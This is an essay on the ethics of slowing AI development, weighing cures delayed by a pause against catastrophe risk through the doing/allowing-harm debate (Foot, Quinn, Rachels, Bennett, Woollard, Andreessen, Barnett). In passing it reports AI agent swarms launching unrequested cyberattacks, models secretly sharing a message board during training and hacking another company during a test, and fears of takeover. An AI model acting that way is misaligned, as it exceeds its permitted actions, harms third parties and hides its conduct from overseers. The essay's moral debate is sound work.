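# Doing harm, allowing harm and the benefits lost by slowing AI

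## The question and the distinctions it depends on

Advanced artificial intelligence may produce cures for diseases that now kill people. It may also cause a catastrophe that kills everyone or nearly everyone. Deliberately slowing its development would probably delay the cures, and it might make the catastrophe less likely. How to weigh these effects depends partly on how many lives are at stake on each side. It also depends on whether doing harm is worse than allowing it, which moral philosophers debated long before AI.

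Suppose a government pauses AI for a year, which delays a cancer cure by a year, and a patient whom the cure would have saved dies in the meantime. Now suppose instead that there is no pause, and an AI system escapes its developers' control and kills someone of the same age with as many years left to live. Both people would have lived if someone had chosen differently. People disagree about whether those who paused AI are responsible for the patient's death in the same way that those who built the system are responsible for its victim's death.

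The patient is a realistic figure. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He also believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, but the essay is a plea to slow AI down.

### Doing and allowing

*Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a simple pair of cases. In one, a man pushes someone's head under water and the victim drowns. In the other, a bystander sees that a stranger in deep water cannot swim, and leaves him to drown. The first man does harm because he is the source of the death. The bystander allows harm because he fails to prevent a death that would have happened even if he had never existed. Both bear some responsibility, since each could have kept someone alive.

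The asymmetry is the claim that doing harm needs a stronger justification than allowing an equal harm. Consequentialists, who judge conduct by its results, reject it, while almost all of their opponents accept some version of it. The asymmetry also matters outside AI. Without it, it is hard to object to bombing civilians whenever that would reduce the total deaths in a war, and equally hard to explain why there is no outcry at the failure to save the millions of children who die of malnutrition, dehydration and measles.

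It is disputed whether a pause does harm or only allows it. The two AI deaths seem to fit the drowning cases, since cancer kills the patient and the pause only fails to stop it, whereas something people built kills the victim of the catastrophe. But the pause also stops other people who were on their way to a cure, which may make it a way of doing harm. The classification may also depend on the agent. A firm that builds a lethal system may stand in a different relation to the resulting death than a government that lets the firm build it.

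### Four distinctions that are easy to confuse with it

Doing harm usually involves acting, and allowing harm usually involves not acting, but there are exceptions. In Philippa Foot's example, an actor spoils a performance by failing to turn up, and so does harm through an omission. In Jonathan Bennett's, a benefactor telephones her attorney to cancel a payment, and a starving child then dies. She has acted, but arguably she has only allowed the death. Philosophers still disagree about how to classify both examples. In the case of AI, passing a law is plainly an act and leaving a model untrained is plainly an omission, but this doesn't settle who does harm and who allows it.

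The distinction between doing and allowing harm is also separate from intention. A driver can kill a pedestrian without noticing, and someone who lets a child drown in order to inherit his fortune has allowed a death even though he intended it. Intention also does little to distinguish patients' deaths during a pause in AI development from deaths in an AI catastrophe. Legislators who vote for a pause do not want patients to die, and developers do not want a catastrophe. At most, each group foresees that its choice may lead to deaths.

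Whether someone does harm or allows it is also a separate question from how much effort avoiding the harm would take. Refraining from killing is usually easier than saving people, but there are exceptions. Throwing a life preserver is easy, while a person whose light vehicle has lost its brakes may have to cling to a tree to keep it from running into a pedestrian. Much of the argument about slowing AI concerns the cost to the firms that would have to do it. A high cost may excuse a great deal, but a firm that does harm to avoid that cost is still doing harm, not allowing it.

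The likelihood of a harm is probably the hardest thing to keep separate from whether it is done or allowed, because the catastrophe and the loss of the cure are both only risks. A poisoner who slips small doses into her victim's meals kills him even if he had a 20% chance of surviving them. If only one person can water a plant and she neglects it, its death is certain, but she still merely allows it to die. By the same reasoning, an unlikely catastrophe would still be something its makers did, and a pause that was certain to result in deaths would not be a killing for that reason alone. Probability matters when estimating how many deaths to expect from each choice, whether that choice does harm or allows it.

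### How bad a death is, and what could justify it

Someone can think the two AI deaths are equally bad and still deny that the choices behind them need equal justification. The best-known argument against the asymmetry shows the problem with conflating these two claims.

In 1975 James Rachels described two men, Smith and Jones, each with a young cousin in the bath. Smith drowns his cousin. Jones means to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and lets him die. Rachels asks readers to agree that Smith behaves no worse than Jones, and concludes that killing is in itself no worse than letting die.

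Warren Quinn replied in 1989 that this misunderstands what defenders of the asymmetry claim. He argued that the right against being killed is harder to override than the right to be saved, so killing takes much stronger reasons to justify. It does not follow that an unjustified killing is worse than an unjustified letting die. Quinn drew an analogy with privacy. A householder's right to keep out the police is easier to override than the right to keep out ordinary citizens, yet an unjustified break-in by the police is, if anything, worse. Similarly, Jones would need weaker reasons than Smith to justify what he did, but he has none, so the difference does not excuse him.

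Most defenders of the asymmetry assert only this difference in justification, but some go further. Scott Hill adds a case in which a man finds his cousin drowning and chooses to kill him rather than let him die, and argues that this man behaves worse than both Smith and Jones. Frances Kamm holds that one could permissibly kill Smith, but not Jones, if doing so would bring the child back to life.

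The weaker claim is enough for the argument about AI. Supporters of a pause cannot dismiss a patient's death because a disease killed him. He loses as many years as a victim of the catastrophe does, and whoever chose to delay the cure must justify that choice. Opponents of a pause cannot conclude that delaying a cure is as hard to justify as killing just because the deaths are equally bad. Classifying an act as killing or letting die also doesn't settle whether it is acceptable, since killing in self-defence can be acceptable and parents who let a child starve have done something appalling. If enough patients die waiting for a cure, a pause may be unjustified even though allowing deaths is easier to justify than killing.

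### What slowing AI covers at the end of 2026

Slowing AI means any deliberate reduction in the pace of advanced AI. As of December 2026, the phrase covers measures that otherwise have little in common.

A firm can hold back its own model. Anthropic has delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the main reasons are to secure the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour fits what its makers intend. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Its CEO, Amodei, had recommended 60 to 90 days,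 according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had by then announced a pause, which sounds stronger. After Florida asked a judge in September to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight, a spokesperson said that OpenAI had paused training its most capable models until it had additional safeguards, as reported in Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

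Critics doubt that such steps amount to much. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He wants the car stopped, and thinks Anthropic is offering to slow to about 85. AI development can also be slower than it would otherwise have been and still be accelerating. According to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026), Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly in November as it had a year before. Whether AI has been slowed depends on the pace it would otherwise have kept. The same baseline applies to a forgone benefit, which is a good that would have come about had nobody slowed AI. A patient can therefore lose a cure to a slowdown even in a year when research moves faster than ever.

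A coordinated slowdown would spare firms the disadvantage of slowing alone. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for such a slowdown. But coordination carries a legal risk. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that AI users in Florida and California have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google, alleging that the companies' public agreement to slow down together illegally restrains competition.

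Legislation can force AI firms to take steps they won't take voluntarily. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause development of the most advanced systems until a new federal department had written safety rules, and would permanently ban artificial superintelligence. The bill defines superintelligence as any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or is capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, describes the bill as unlikely to pass.

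Finally, a rule can slow AI even if nobody intends it to. The same bill would require federal approval before a firm deploys an advanced system. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for legislation on risk assessment, testing and auditing, alongside explicit speed limits. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Such checks take time, so they may delay a cure.

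### The September calls and the November lawsuit

In his first essay, published on 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident at OpenAI in which a swarm of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had launched cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers spent that time on alignment.

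He said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and he conceded that not building AI "deprives humanity of benefits". In November he called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", citing those benefits, the danger of authoritarian states building it first, and his belief that AI can be built safely. So the person making the most prominent call to slow AI accepts that the patient's side of the comparison matters.

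Other industry leaders agreed within hours. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match Anthropic's commitment to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", as quoted in Day's *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown* (2026). Governments were less enthusiastic: President Trump said he wanted to keep the American lead over China, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson spoke of "fearmongering", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*.

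Two months later, on 12 November, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. These four nonprofits are asking for much more, a court order that would stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). They are suing under California's unfair competition law and also accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance.

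Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the OpenAI incident, then cites the executives' own warnings, including Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". The plaintiffs use the language of doing harm, describing systems that are "already autonomously breaking the law and causing harm" and holding the companies that build them responsible. These are allegations. The day after the filing, Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) found no reported ruling.

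Writers who take up the moral comparison directly hold four main positions. The first is that slowing AI kills people, so whoever delays a cure is responsible for the deaths of those who die waiting for it. The second is that caution does cause people to lose benefits, but this loss is not a harm that anyone does to them, so weaker reasons can justify it. The third judges delay by its effect on the life expectancy of people now alive, weighing their yearly chance of dying from ordinary causes against the chance that AI kills everyone. The fourth is that a delay of years or even decades matters little compared with extinction, because extinction would also prevent the lives of all the people who might have come later.

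## The view that slowing AI kills people

Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the web browser company Netscape and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, states this view bluntly in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that deaths preventable by AI "that was prevented from existing" are "a form of murder".

He thinks medicine is in the stone age compared with what people and machines could do together, and that AI could prevent deaths from scores of common causes, including car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. He also thinks technology is the only perpetual source of growth, and that everything good depends on growth. Someone who believes this won't see pausing AI as a neutral way to keep everyone safe while deciding what to do.

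In *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*, the journalist James Pethokoukis asked Andreessen to defend his claim that slowing AI is a form of murder, which Pethokoukis considered an obvious truth. Andreessen began with the nineteenth-century economist Frédéric Bastiat, who contrasted the effects of a policy that people see with those they don't. Andreessen argues that when something useful is kept from existing, the loss is real even though nobody sees it. His example is nuclear power. By his account, the American regulator approved no new plant for 40 years, while around the world millions of people a year die from the smoke of fires in their homes. He thinks the medical advances lost by holding back AI are similar, and that the resulting deaths are "every bit as severe and important" as shootings.

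This claim is narrower than the manifesto's. Saying that a preventable death is as bad as a shooting compares two deaths, whereas "murder" describes what somebody did. The nuclear example also treats two different cases as one. The regulator did block American reactors, but families who burn wood indoors mostly lack clean energy because nobody has supplied it, not because an agency in Washington forbade it. Their deaths look like the result of a failure to help, and critics of the manifesto would say the same of many deaths during a pause.

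Andreessen has continued with the theme. On 1 January 2026 his firm reposted Horowitz and Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (2023), a podcast episode on the essay. In a June interview, Andreessen and Girishankar's *Beyond P(doom)* (2026), he argued that many of the biggest barriers to progress are institutional, and blamed regulation, policy choices and a lack of infrastructure. He is also now a member of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, according to CSIS's *Beyond P(doom)*, the think tank's page for the interview.

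Other writers took the patients' side after Amodei's September essay. Stinson (2026) argued in *If Whoever Wins AI Wins, Why Are We Preventing It From Reaching...*, on the conservative site Townhall, that slowing medical AI puts patients at risk. Two days later TIME ran *The Case Against Pacing the AI Frontier* (Kumar, 2026) by Ravi Kumar S, chief executive of the IT services company Cognizant (Fortune, *Ravi Kumar S*), so opposition to pacing now extends beyond venture capitalists. In November, Newton (2026) pointed out in *Why a slowdown on AI could cost patients their lives* that AI is already helping physicians treat patients, and asked why anyone should wait because of speculation.

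But doctors could keep using the tools they already have during a pause in training frontier models. A rule requiring approval before deployment, like the one in the Sanders and Casar bill, could delay new medical products, but only those that run on the advanced systems it covers. The accelerationist case therefore has to rest mainly on cures that don't exist yet.

### Barnett's case from the interests of living people

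Matthew Barnett has made that case more carefully on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to work out how to do the most good. Many of its users are longtermists, who think the effects of our choices on the far future matter most. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) replies that nobody can predict such effects. He notes that experts disagree about what a housing policy will do over twenty or thirty years, and concludes that claims about billions of years aren't credible. He would rather judge AI by what it does for the billions of people alive today, who stand to live longer and become more prosperous.

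Nobody can say in advance which of these people would die because of a delay. But all of them already exist, so the argument doesn't depend on how much weight to give people who may never be born. Barnett is also a consequentialist and doesn't find the act–omission distinction compelling. He counts a death from an uncured disease as much as a death caused by an AI system, and he doesn't judge supporters of a pause more leniently for merely allowing a death.

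He would still accept a one-year delay that cut the probability of human extinction by ten percentage points, but he would reject a ten-year delay that cut it by one point, because nearly a billion people whom AI might have saved would die in that decade.

These two verdicts rest on a comparison of expected deaths. With eight billion people alive, ten percentage points of extinction risk amount to 800 million expected deaths, against roughly 100 million for a year's delay at Barnett's rate. One percentage point amounts to 80 million, against nearly a billion for the decade. The expected deaths are equal when each year of delay removes about 1.25 percentage points of risk. Barnett's estimate of annual deaths looks high, since only about 60 million people a year die of all causes, and at that rate the break-even point is 0.75 percentage points. Even this lower figure assumes that AI would have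 saved everyone who died during the delay. It also counts deaths rather than years of life lost.

Barnett favours accelerating AI because he thinks extinction is very unlikely and delay would barely reduce the risk. Planes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely, found the faults and fixed them, and he expects AI to become safer in the same way. He also argues that any system powerful enough to kill everyone could also help them enormously. If AI could quickly invent the molecular machines in Eliezer Yudkowsky's extinction scenario, the same technology could be used to cure ageing.

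The second argument shows that the two outcomes require similar power, but not that they are equally likely, and a system that nobody controls may never be put to work on ageing. The comparison with planes is also incomplete, because engineers are still around to learn from a crash, whereas nobody would be left to learn from extinction. In a comment on Barnett's post, titotal also pointed out that people find it harder to adapt to a technology when it changes very quickly. If safety comes from experience, that is a reason to allow time to gain it.

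Some of the evidence has also changed since January, when Barnett wrote that he saw no empirical basis for thinking that the good behaviour of current models was a deceptive performance. Over the summer, OpenAI discovered that for months its models had had access during training to what amounted to a shared message board. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* (2026), this came to light only after the models had hacked another company, Hugging Face, during a cybersecurity test. The incident shows that a leading developer can miss something important for months, which makes good conduct in ordinary conversations weaker evidence of safety. It doesn't prove that the models had been feigning good behaviour.

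### The argument step by step

The claim that slowing AI kills people can be set out as an argument with four premises:

1. Advanced AI would save lives.
2. Slowing AI means that it saves fewer.
3. Those who slow it know this.
4. Knowingly bringing about avoidable deaths is killing, or is as bad as killing.

It follows that those who slow AI kill people, or do something as bad.

The first premise is the safest because it requires only that AI would save some people who would otherwise die. Huffington (2026), in *We Need a Cure for AI Health Hype*, calls predictions that AI will cure all diseases overblown and oversimplified, but the premise could be true even if she is right.

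It matters which kind of AI would save them, though. Another commenter suggested speeding up specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, while slowing the language models that cause most of the worry. Barnett replied in March that this wouldn't be enough. He argued that more spending on medical research in 1925 would not have produced MRI scanners, because they also needed industries that did not yet exist, such as large-scale helium liquefaction. He expects the big medical gains to come from general-purpose AI agents that can do human jobs across the economy, and he accepts that their usefulness also makes them dangerous.

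If he is right, it is hard to slow the risky systems without also slowing the cures. But his MRI example also suggests that a month of faster AI doesn't always bring a cure a month closer. Where a treatment has to wait for factories or supply chains, a short pause in AI may delay patients' treatment by less than it delays the developers' work.

The second premise is true of some slowdowns and doubtful for others. Mowshowitz reports that Dean Ball, who signed the July letter on pacing the frontier, has in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress still much faster than today's. Patients could still lose out compared with no slowdown, but far less than under a ten-year halt. At Barnett's rate, postponing every cure by six weeks would lead to about 11 million more deaths. But Anthropic's six-week training delay affects one company's next model, and there is little reason to think it will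 delay every cure by that long.

A slowdown could even bring some benefits sooner. In The Straits Times' *Going faster will only slow AI down* (2026), John Thornhill warns that without stronger safeguards, a disaster could provoke a public backlash and excessive regulation. *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) makes a similar point: "slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". Andreessen's own example of nuclear power fits this rather well, since the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island hardened American opposition to it.

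The July letter also presents buying time as a way "to realize AI's potential", in the passage Reece (2026) quotes. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that pacing may slow the United States little or not at all overall. He also argues that the country has room to pace because its real advantage over China is having about nine times as much computing power for AI.

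The second premise still applies to a long pause. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. If that slowdown worked as intended and no disaster would have happened without it, many people would probably die of diseases that faster AI would have cured.

The third premise fits some people, including Amodei. But a legislator who thinks the medical promises are hype doesn't know that a pause will lead to deaths, and an official who writes a testing rule may never have considered it. Many supporters of a slowdown also expect it to reduce total deaths, even if they know that some patients will die waiting.

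The main problem is with the fourth premise, because "bringing about" a death can mean two things. It can mean only that the person would have lived if someone had chosen differently. A pause does bring about deaths in that sense, but so does a bystander who leaves a stranger to drown, and anyone who accepts the asymmetry will deny that the bystander has killed anybody. It can also mean being the source of the death, as a poisoner is. The fourth premise is much more plausible in that sense, but the first three no longer establish that a pause brings about deaths. The argument seems to work only because it uses the first sense in the first three premises and the second sense in the fourth.

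A consequentialist can reply that letting people die is not killing but is just as bad. This applies to much more than AI. An investor who backs a games company when the same money would have saved lives in a vaccine laboratory also lets people die, and so does anyone who buys a luxury instead of paying for a child's measles treatment. Some consequentialists accept that implication. But if slowing AI is murder on these grounds, so is much of ordinary life, and calling it murder no longer singles out the people who want to slow AI.

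Andreessen's wording suggests a better reply. He writes of AI that somebody "prevented" from existing, and the investor did not prevent any AI from existing. Barnett similarly likens a legal pause to holding a gun to a surgeon's head. If stopping a rescuer is a way of doing harm, the fourth premise could apply to governments that ban AI research but not to everyone who fails to fund it. It would then apply much less strongly to a company that holds back its own model.

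### Why "murder" claims too much

Even if a pause did kill people, it would not necessarily be murder. Murder requires some kind of intention and violates the victim's right not to be killed. Causing a death is not enough, since fatal accidents and killings in self-defence are not murder.

Supporters of a pause don't aim at patients' deaths, but this is not a complete defence. The Model Penal Code, which has influenced the criminal law of many American states, counts it as murder to kill someone knowingly as well as on purpose. A government that halted AI for ten years might be practically certain that somebody would die for lack of a cure. But governments make choices like this all the time. A minister who sets a speed limit of 70 miles an hour instead of 50 can be practically certain that more people will die on the roads, but she doesn't kill them, and no prosecutor charges her with murder.

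It is also hard to say which of the patient's rights a pause would violate. He has a right not to be poisoned, but he can hardly have the same sort of right to a drug that nobody has invented, since that would oblige someone to invent it. A right that others not obstruct the people trying to save him is easier to defend, but few would think it absolute, because some rescue attempts endanger everyone nearby. Barnett also appeals to a presumption of liberty, the view that people should be free to innovate unless there is good reason to stop them. That liberty belongs to the developers, so a government that restricted it without good reason would wrong them, but it would not thereby murder a patient.

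Andreessen may not mean "murder" literally. In a passage quoted by 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation "Is a Form of Murder"*, he also writes that "our enemies are not bad people" but bad ideas. It would be odd to write this about people he considered murderers. It fits better with his remark to Pethokoukis that the unseen deaths matter as much as the visible ones.

The objections don't refute that weaker claim. If a slowdown would lead to deaths, that counts heavily against it, and whoever imposes it owes the people who may die a justification. The usual justification is that a slowdown makes a catastrophe less likely, so the accelerationist case depends on how likely a catastrophe is. In an earlier post, *The standard case for delaying AI*, Barnett accepts that delay would seem rational to someone who thinks AI will probably wipe out humanity. He recommends acceleration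 to those who put the risk relatively low, "such as below 15%".

Many of the people calling for a slowdown put the risk higher. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who signed the July letter, puts the chance of an outcome about as bad as extinction or worse at roughly 40%, according to Mowshowitz. If Thomas is right and time spent on safety would substantially reduce that chance, Barnett's own method of counting would favour a delay.

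## The view that lost benefits are a cost but not a harm done

Barnett gives every expected death the same weight, whatever its cause. Others accept that slowing AI may lead to more deaths, but think those deaths count for less than deaths caused by AI. If they are right, building a risky system can be wrong even if it would probably save more people than it would kill.

Foot's *Killing and Letting Die* (1984) describes two cases that show why many people find this view plausible. In the first, a driver is hurrying in a jeep to save five people from the incoming tide when she hears that someone else needs rescuing from a different disaster. She doesn't have time for both, so she carries on, and the one person dies. Most people think she may do this. In the second, a man is stuck on the narrow, rocky road, and the driver can reach the five only by running him over. Nothing except the jeep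 threatens him, but if she stops, the five will drown. Most people think she has to stop.

In both versions she chooses between one death and five. If she may leave one person to die but may not run one over, something other than the number of deaths must matter.

Patients waiting for a cure are like the five people in the water, and a developer racing to help them with a system that might escape control is like a driver speeding along a road where people may be standing. The comparison isn't exact, because Foot's driver knows she will kill the man, whereas the developer only runs a risk, and a catastrophe would also kill the patients. Another of Foot's examples is closer in some ways. She says we could not knowingly expose someone to deadly fumes while making a substance that would save many lives, even if the poisoning were only a side effect. AI companies don't want anyone to die either,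 and what they are making might save many people. By Foot's reasoning, that would not excuse them for killing others as a side effect.

The break-even point of 0.75 percentage points of extinction risk for each year of delay counts all deaths equally, so her verdict would change it. If saving five people doesn't justify killing one, a death that developers cause must weigh more than five times as much as a death they fail to prevent, and the break-even point falls below 0.15 points. A ten-year delay that removed only one point of risk would still be worthwhile only if the weight were above 7.5. These figures depend on giving the asymmetry a fixed weight and counting a risk of killing as a fraction of a killing, which many of its defenders wouldn't accept. They do show that the asymmetry can greatly strengthen the case for delay without being enough to justify every delay.

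### Where a harm comes from

Foot explains the driver's two choices by asking who started the sequence of events that leads to a death. Coroners identify such a sequence when they say what someone died of.

*Doing vs. Allowing Harm* explains that Foot distinguishes four ways a person can be involved in a harmful sequence of events. On her account, a person does harm if they start the sequence or sustain it when it would otherwise have stopped. They allow harm if they remove a barrier that would have stopped the sequence, which Foot calls enabling, or if they simply don't prevent it.

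A company that deploys a system which then attacks a hospital's computers has started a harmful sequence, and if it keeps supplying the system with computing power, it sustains the attack. Regulators who pause AI development don't cause the mutations that start a tumour or make the tumour grow. The pause might still remove a barrier to the disease. Foot holds that removing a barrier is always a way of allowing harm, but many philosophers disagree.

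Some people who would die because of a long pause are not yet ill, so it may sound odd to say that the pause leaves them in a danger they already face. Quinn raised this problem with an example in which a man who usually refuels his elderly neighbour's furnace rushes off to save some friends instead, and the neighbour dies of cold. The neighbour wasn't in danger beforehand, but the man has surely let him die rather than killed him. The philosopher Fiona Woollard, in her survey *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, concludes that the threat need not exist already, as long as it is suitably independent of what the agent does. Cancer seems independent of a pause in this way, even for someone who will not develop it for years. Woollard points out that Foot never explains exactly what makes a threat independent.

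It is harder to say how far a catastrophe would be independent of the developers. Woollard (2013) notes in *If This Is My Body* that we don't usually say someone has done a harm if the sequence leading to it ran wholly through another person's independent will. If a terrorist uses a model to design a virus, its developers may have only allowed the deaths. If the system gets out of control, no other human's decision comes between the developers and the victims. The developers then look much more like the source of the harm, unless the system's own choices count as an independent will. *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* reports Woollard's later argument that the responsibility of people who design and use machines depends partly on norms that society has yet to establish.

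Foot makes an exception for redirecting a danger that already exists. If a runaway tram is heading for five people, she thinks someone may switch it to a track with one person on it, because this diverts a fatal sequence without starting a new one. She also thinks we may divert a flood to an area where fewer people would drown, but may not start a flood to put out a fire, even if the fire would kill more people. Building dangerous AI to cure cancer is more like starting the flood, since an AI catastrophe would be a new threat rather than a redirected one.

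Foot thinks these differences matter because rights against interference usually take more to override than rights to goods or services. Rights against interference are still not absolute, and Foot mentions Elizabeth Anscombe's example of destroying someone's house to stop a fire from spreading. Foot also thinks that refusing to help people can be a gross failure of charity even when they have no right to our help. A legislature that delayed a cure for a trivial reason would be open to this criticism even if it had harmed nobody.

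### Objections from Rachels and Bennett

Rachels denies that the source of a death matters in itself. In *Active and Passive Euthanasia*, he compares his two bathtub cases to an experiment that tests whether air affects burning by putting one candle under a bell jar and leaving a similar one outside. His cases likewise differ only in that Smith kills and Jones lets die. He thinks killing seems worse than letting die only because most of the killings people hear about are murders, while most of the people they hear of letting others die are humane doctors.

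Something similar could distort judgements about AI. People may picture a reckless company chasing profit and a regulator trying to keep everyone safe. They can test for this by imagining the motives reversed, with a charity deploying a risky system to save dying children and an official delaying it to protect an established drug company. If their verdict also reverses, they were probably judging the motives.

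Shelly Kagan found a flaw in Rachels's method, which Woollard explains in the second part of her survey, *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing II*. Other matched pairs give the opposite result. The driver has the same motive and faces the same numbers whether she leaves one person to die or runs one over, yet the two choices seem very different. By Rachels's reasoning, this pair would prove that the distinction does matter. Kagan thinks the mistake is to assume that each factor adds a fixed amount of good or bad to an act, so that a factor which matters anywhere must matter everywhere. Factors might instead interact, with one cancelling or magnifying another. Richard Trammell had earlier made a related point about our ability to notice differences. Two different wines may taste the same when mixed with green persimmon juice, and a motive as bad as wanting a child dead for money could similarly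 hide the difference between doing and allowing harm.

Kagan's reply answers Rachels's objection to the asymmetry but doesn't show that the asymmetry is true, and Kagan is himself one of its critics. The reply also limits what we can conclude about AI from the Driver case. If the distinction between doing and allowing harm can matter in that case but not in Rachels's bathroom case, it might not matter when a government has to choose between two risks to the same eight billion people.

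Jonathan Bennett argues that the distinction between doing and allowing harm has no moral importance. If a man pours salt on a slug, most of the other ways he could have moved at that moment would not have killed it, whereas if he leaves a slug in the path of a car, most of the ways he could have moved would have led to its death. Bennett thinks doing and allowing basically differ in how many other movements would have had the same result, and he sees no reason why that should matter morally. He suggests that killing seems worse than letting die because it is usually easier to avoid. When avoiding a killing is as difficult as saving a life, and everything else is equal, he sees no moral difference.

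On this account, engineers who release a lethal system do harm, because almost nothing else they could have done would have released it. But legislators who vote for a pause may also be doing harm, since most of what they could have done instead would not have stopped anyone's research. Even if they were only allowing harm, Bennett would not excuse them. He thinks "only a muddle" could make someone treat a death he could have prevented as one he had nothing to do with.

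But Bennett's test gives strange results. In an example of Quinn's, if Henry stays completely still, dust will settle and close an electric circuit, setting off an explosion that kills Bill. Almost any movement would save Bill, so Bennett's test counts Henry's keeping still as doing harm, although he seems only to let Bill die. Bennett replies that we wrongly assume nobody can do harm by staying still. A man who finds himself sitting on someone's chest and doesn't move while she suffocates seems to kill her.

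Frances Howard-Snyder's counterexample is harder to explain away. An assassin, Sassan, is about to shoot Victor, while another assassin, Baxter, watches and will shoot Victor himself if Sassan hesitates. Most of Sassan's options would lead to Victor's death, so Bennett's account implies that Sassan merely allows it. But Sassan shoots Victor, which is as clear a case of killing as any. Bennett replied that Sassan still affects exactly when Victor dies. Howard-Snyder then changed the example so that Baxter's bullet would have killed Victor at the same moment.

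This matters for AI because companies and countries are competing. A rival that would release the same system anyway is in Baxter's position. If such a rival exists, holding back may save nobody, which is a serious objection to stopping alone. But if Howard-Snyder is right, a company that kills people by releasing the system still kills them, rather than merely letting them die.

Woollard thinks even Bennett's own distinction may matter morally. Requiring a person to make one particular movement restricts them much more than requiring them to avoid one, because it puts their body at someone else's disposal. This idea is central to the best-developed defences of the asymmetry.

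### Whose body it is

Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, argues that our bodies would not be our own if killing and letting die were equally easy to justify. He first rules out the possibility that the right to be saved is stronger than the right not to be killed. If it were, we could kill two people to save one. But once we set out to do so, the two would be in danger and have a right to be saved, and their combined rights would outweigh the one person's.

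If the two rights are equally strong, whether the driver may run over the man on the road depends only on who has more to lose. The man can refuse only when his loss exceeds the others' gain, and in that case the balance of losses already rules out killing him, so his refusal makes no difference. Quinn concludes that the man "has no real say at all", and that his body in effect belongs to the community, which may use it for the greatest benefit. His body is his own only if his say over it can override the greater needs of others.

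The same reasoning applies to a developer who exposes everyone to a risk of death because patients stand to gain more on balance. The people at risk have no real say over their own lives. Consent would make a difference, since Quinn's right is a right to decide, and a dying patient can agree to take an untested drug. But he can't accept the risk of an AI catastrophe for himself alone, because it would also kill people who would have refused. The argument can't plausibly require unanimous consent to every risk, though, or nobody could drive a car. Some critics think the asymmetry leads to this kind of paralysis, so its defenders have to say which risks are too large to impose.

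Howard-Snyder objects that Quinn has not shown that rights against harm are special. We could instead divide rights into those concerning the upper half of the body and those concerning the lower half, and give one group priority. This rule would also give people some say over their bodies, so Quinn's argument would support it just as well as it supports his own.

Liu, in *A Robust Defence of the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing* (2012), thinks Foot's account has a similar gap, because she doesn't explain why rights against interference are stronger. Liu explains this by counting what goes wrong in each case. Someone who dies because nobody helped him loses his life and his authority over it. Someone who is killed also loses both, but the killer interferes with him unjustly as well, which is a further evil that the killer's reasons must outweigh. Consequentialists can accept this explanation,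 so Barnett could adopt it without giving up his general approach. But it doesn't settle the Driver case, because Liu leaves open whether killing one person is harder to justify than letting five die. Liu also holds that only intentional actions can be unjust interferences, so a developer could object that an AI accident isn't one. The obvious reply is that the developer deployed the AI intentionally, even if it didn't intend the deaths.

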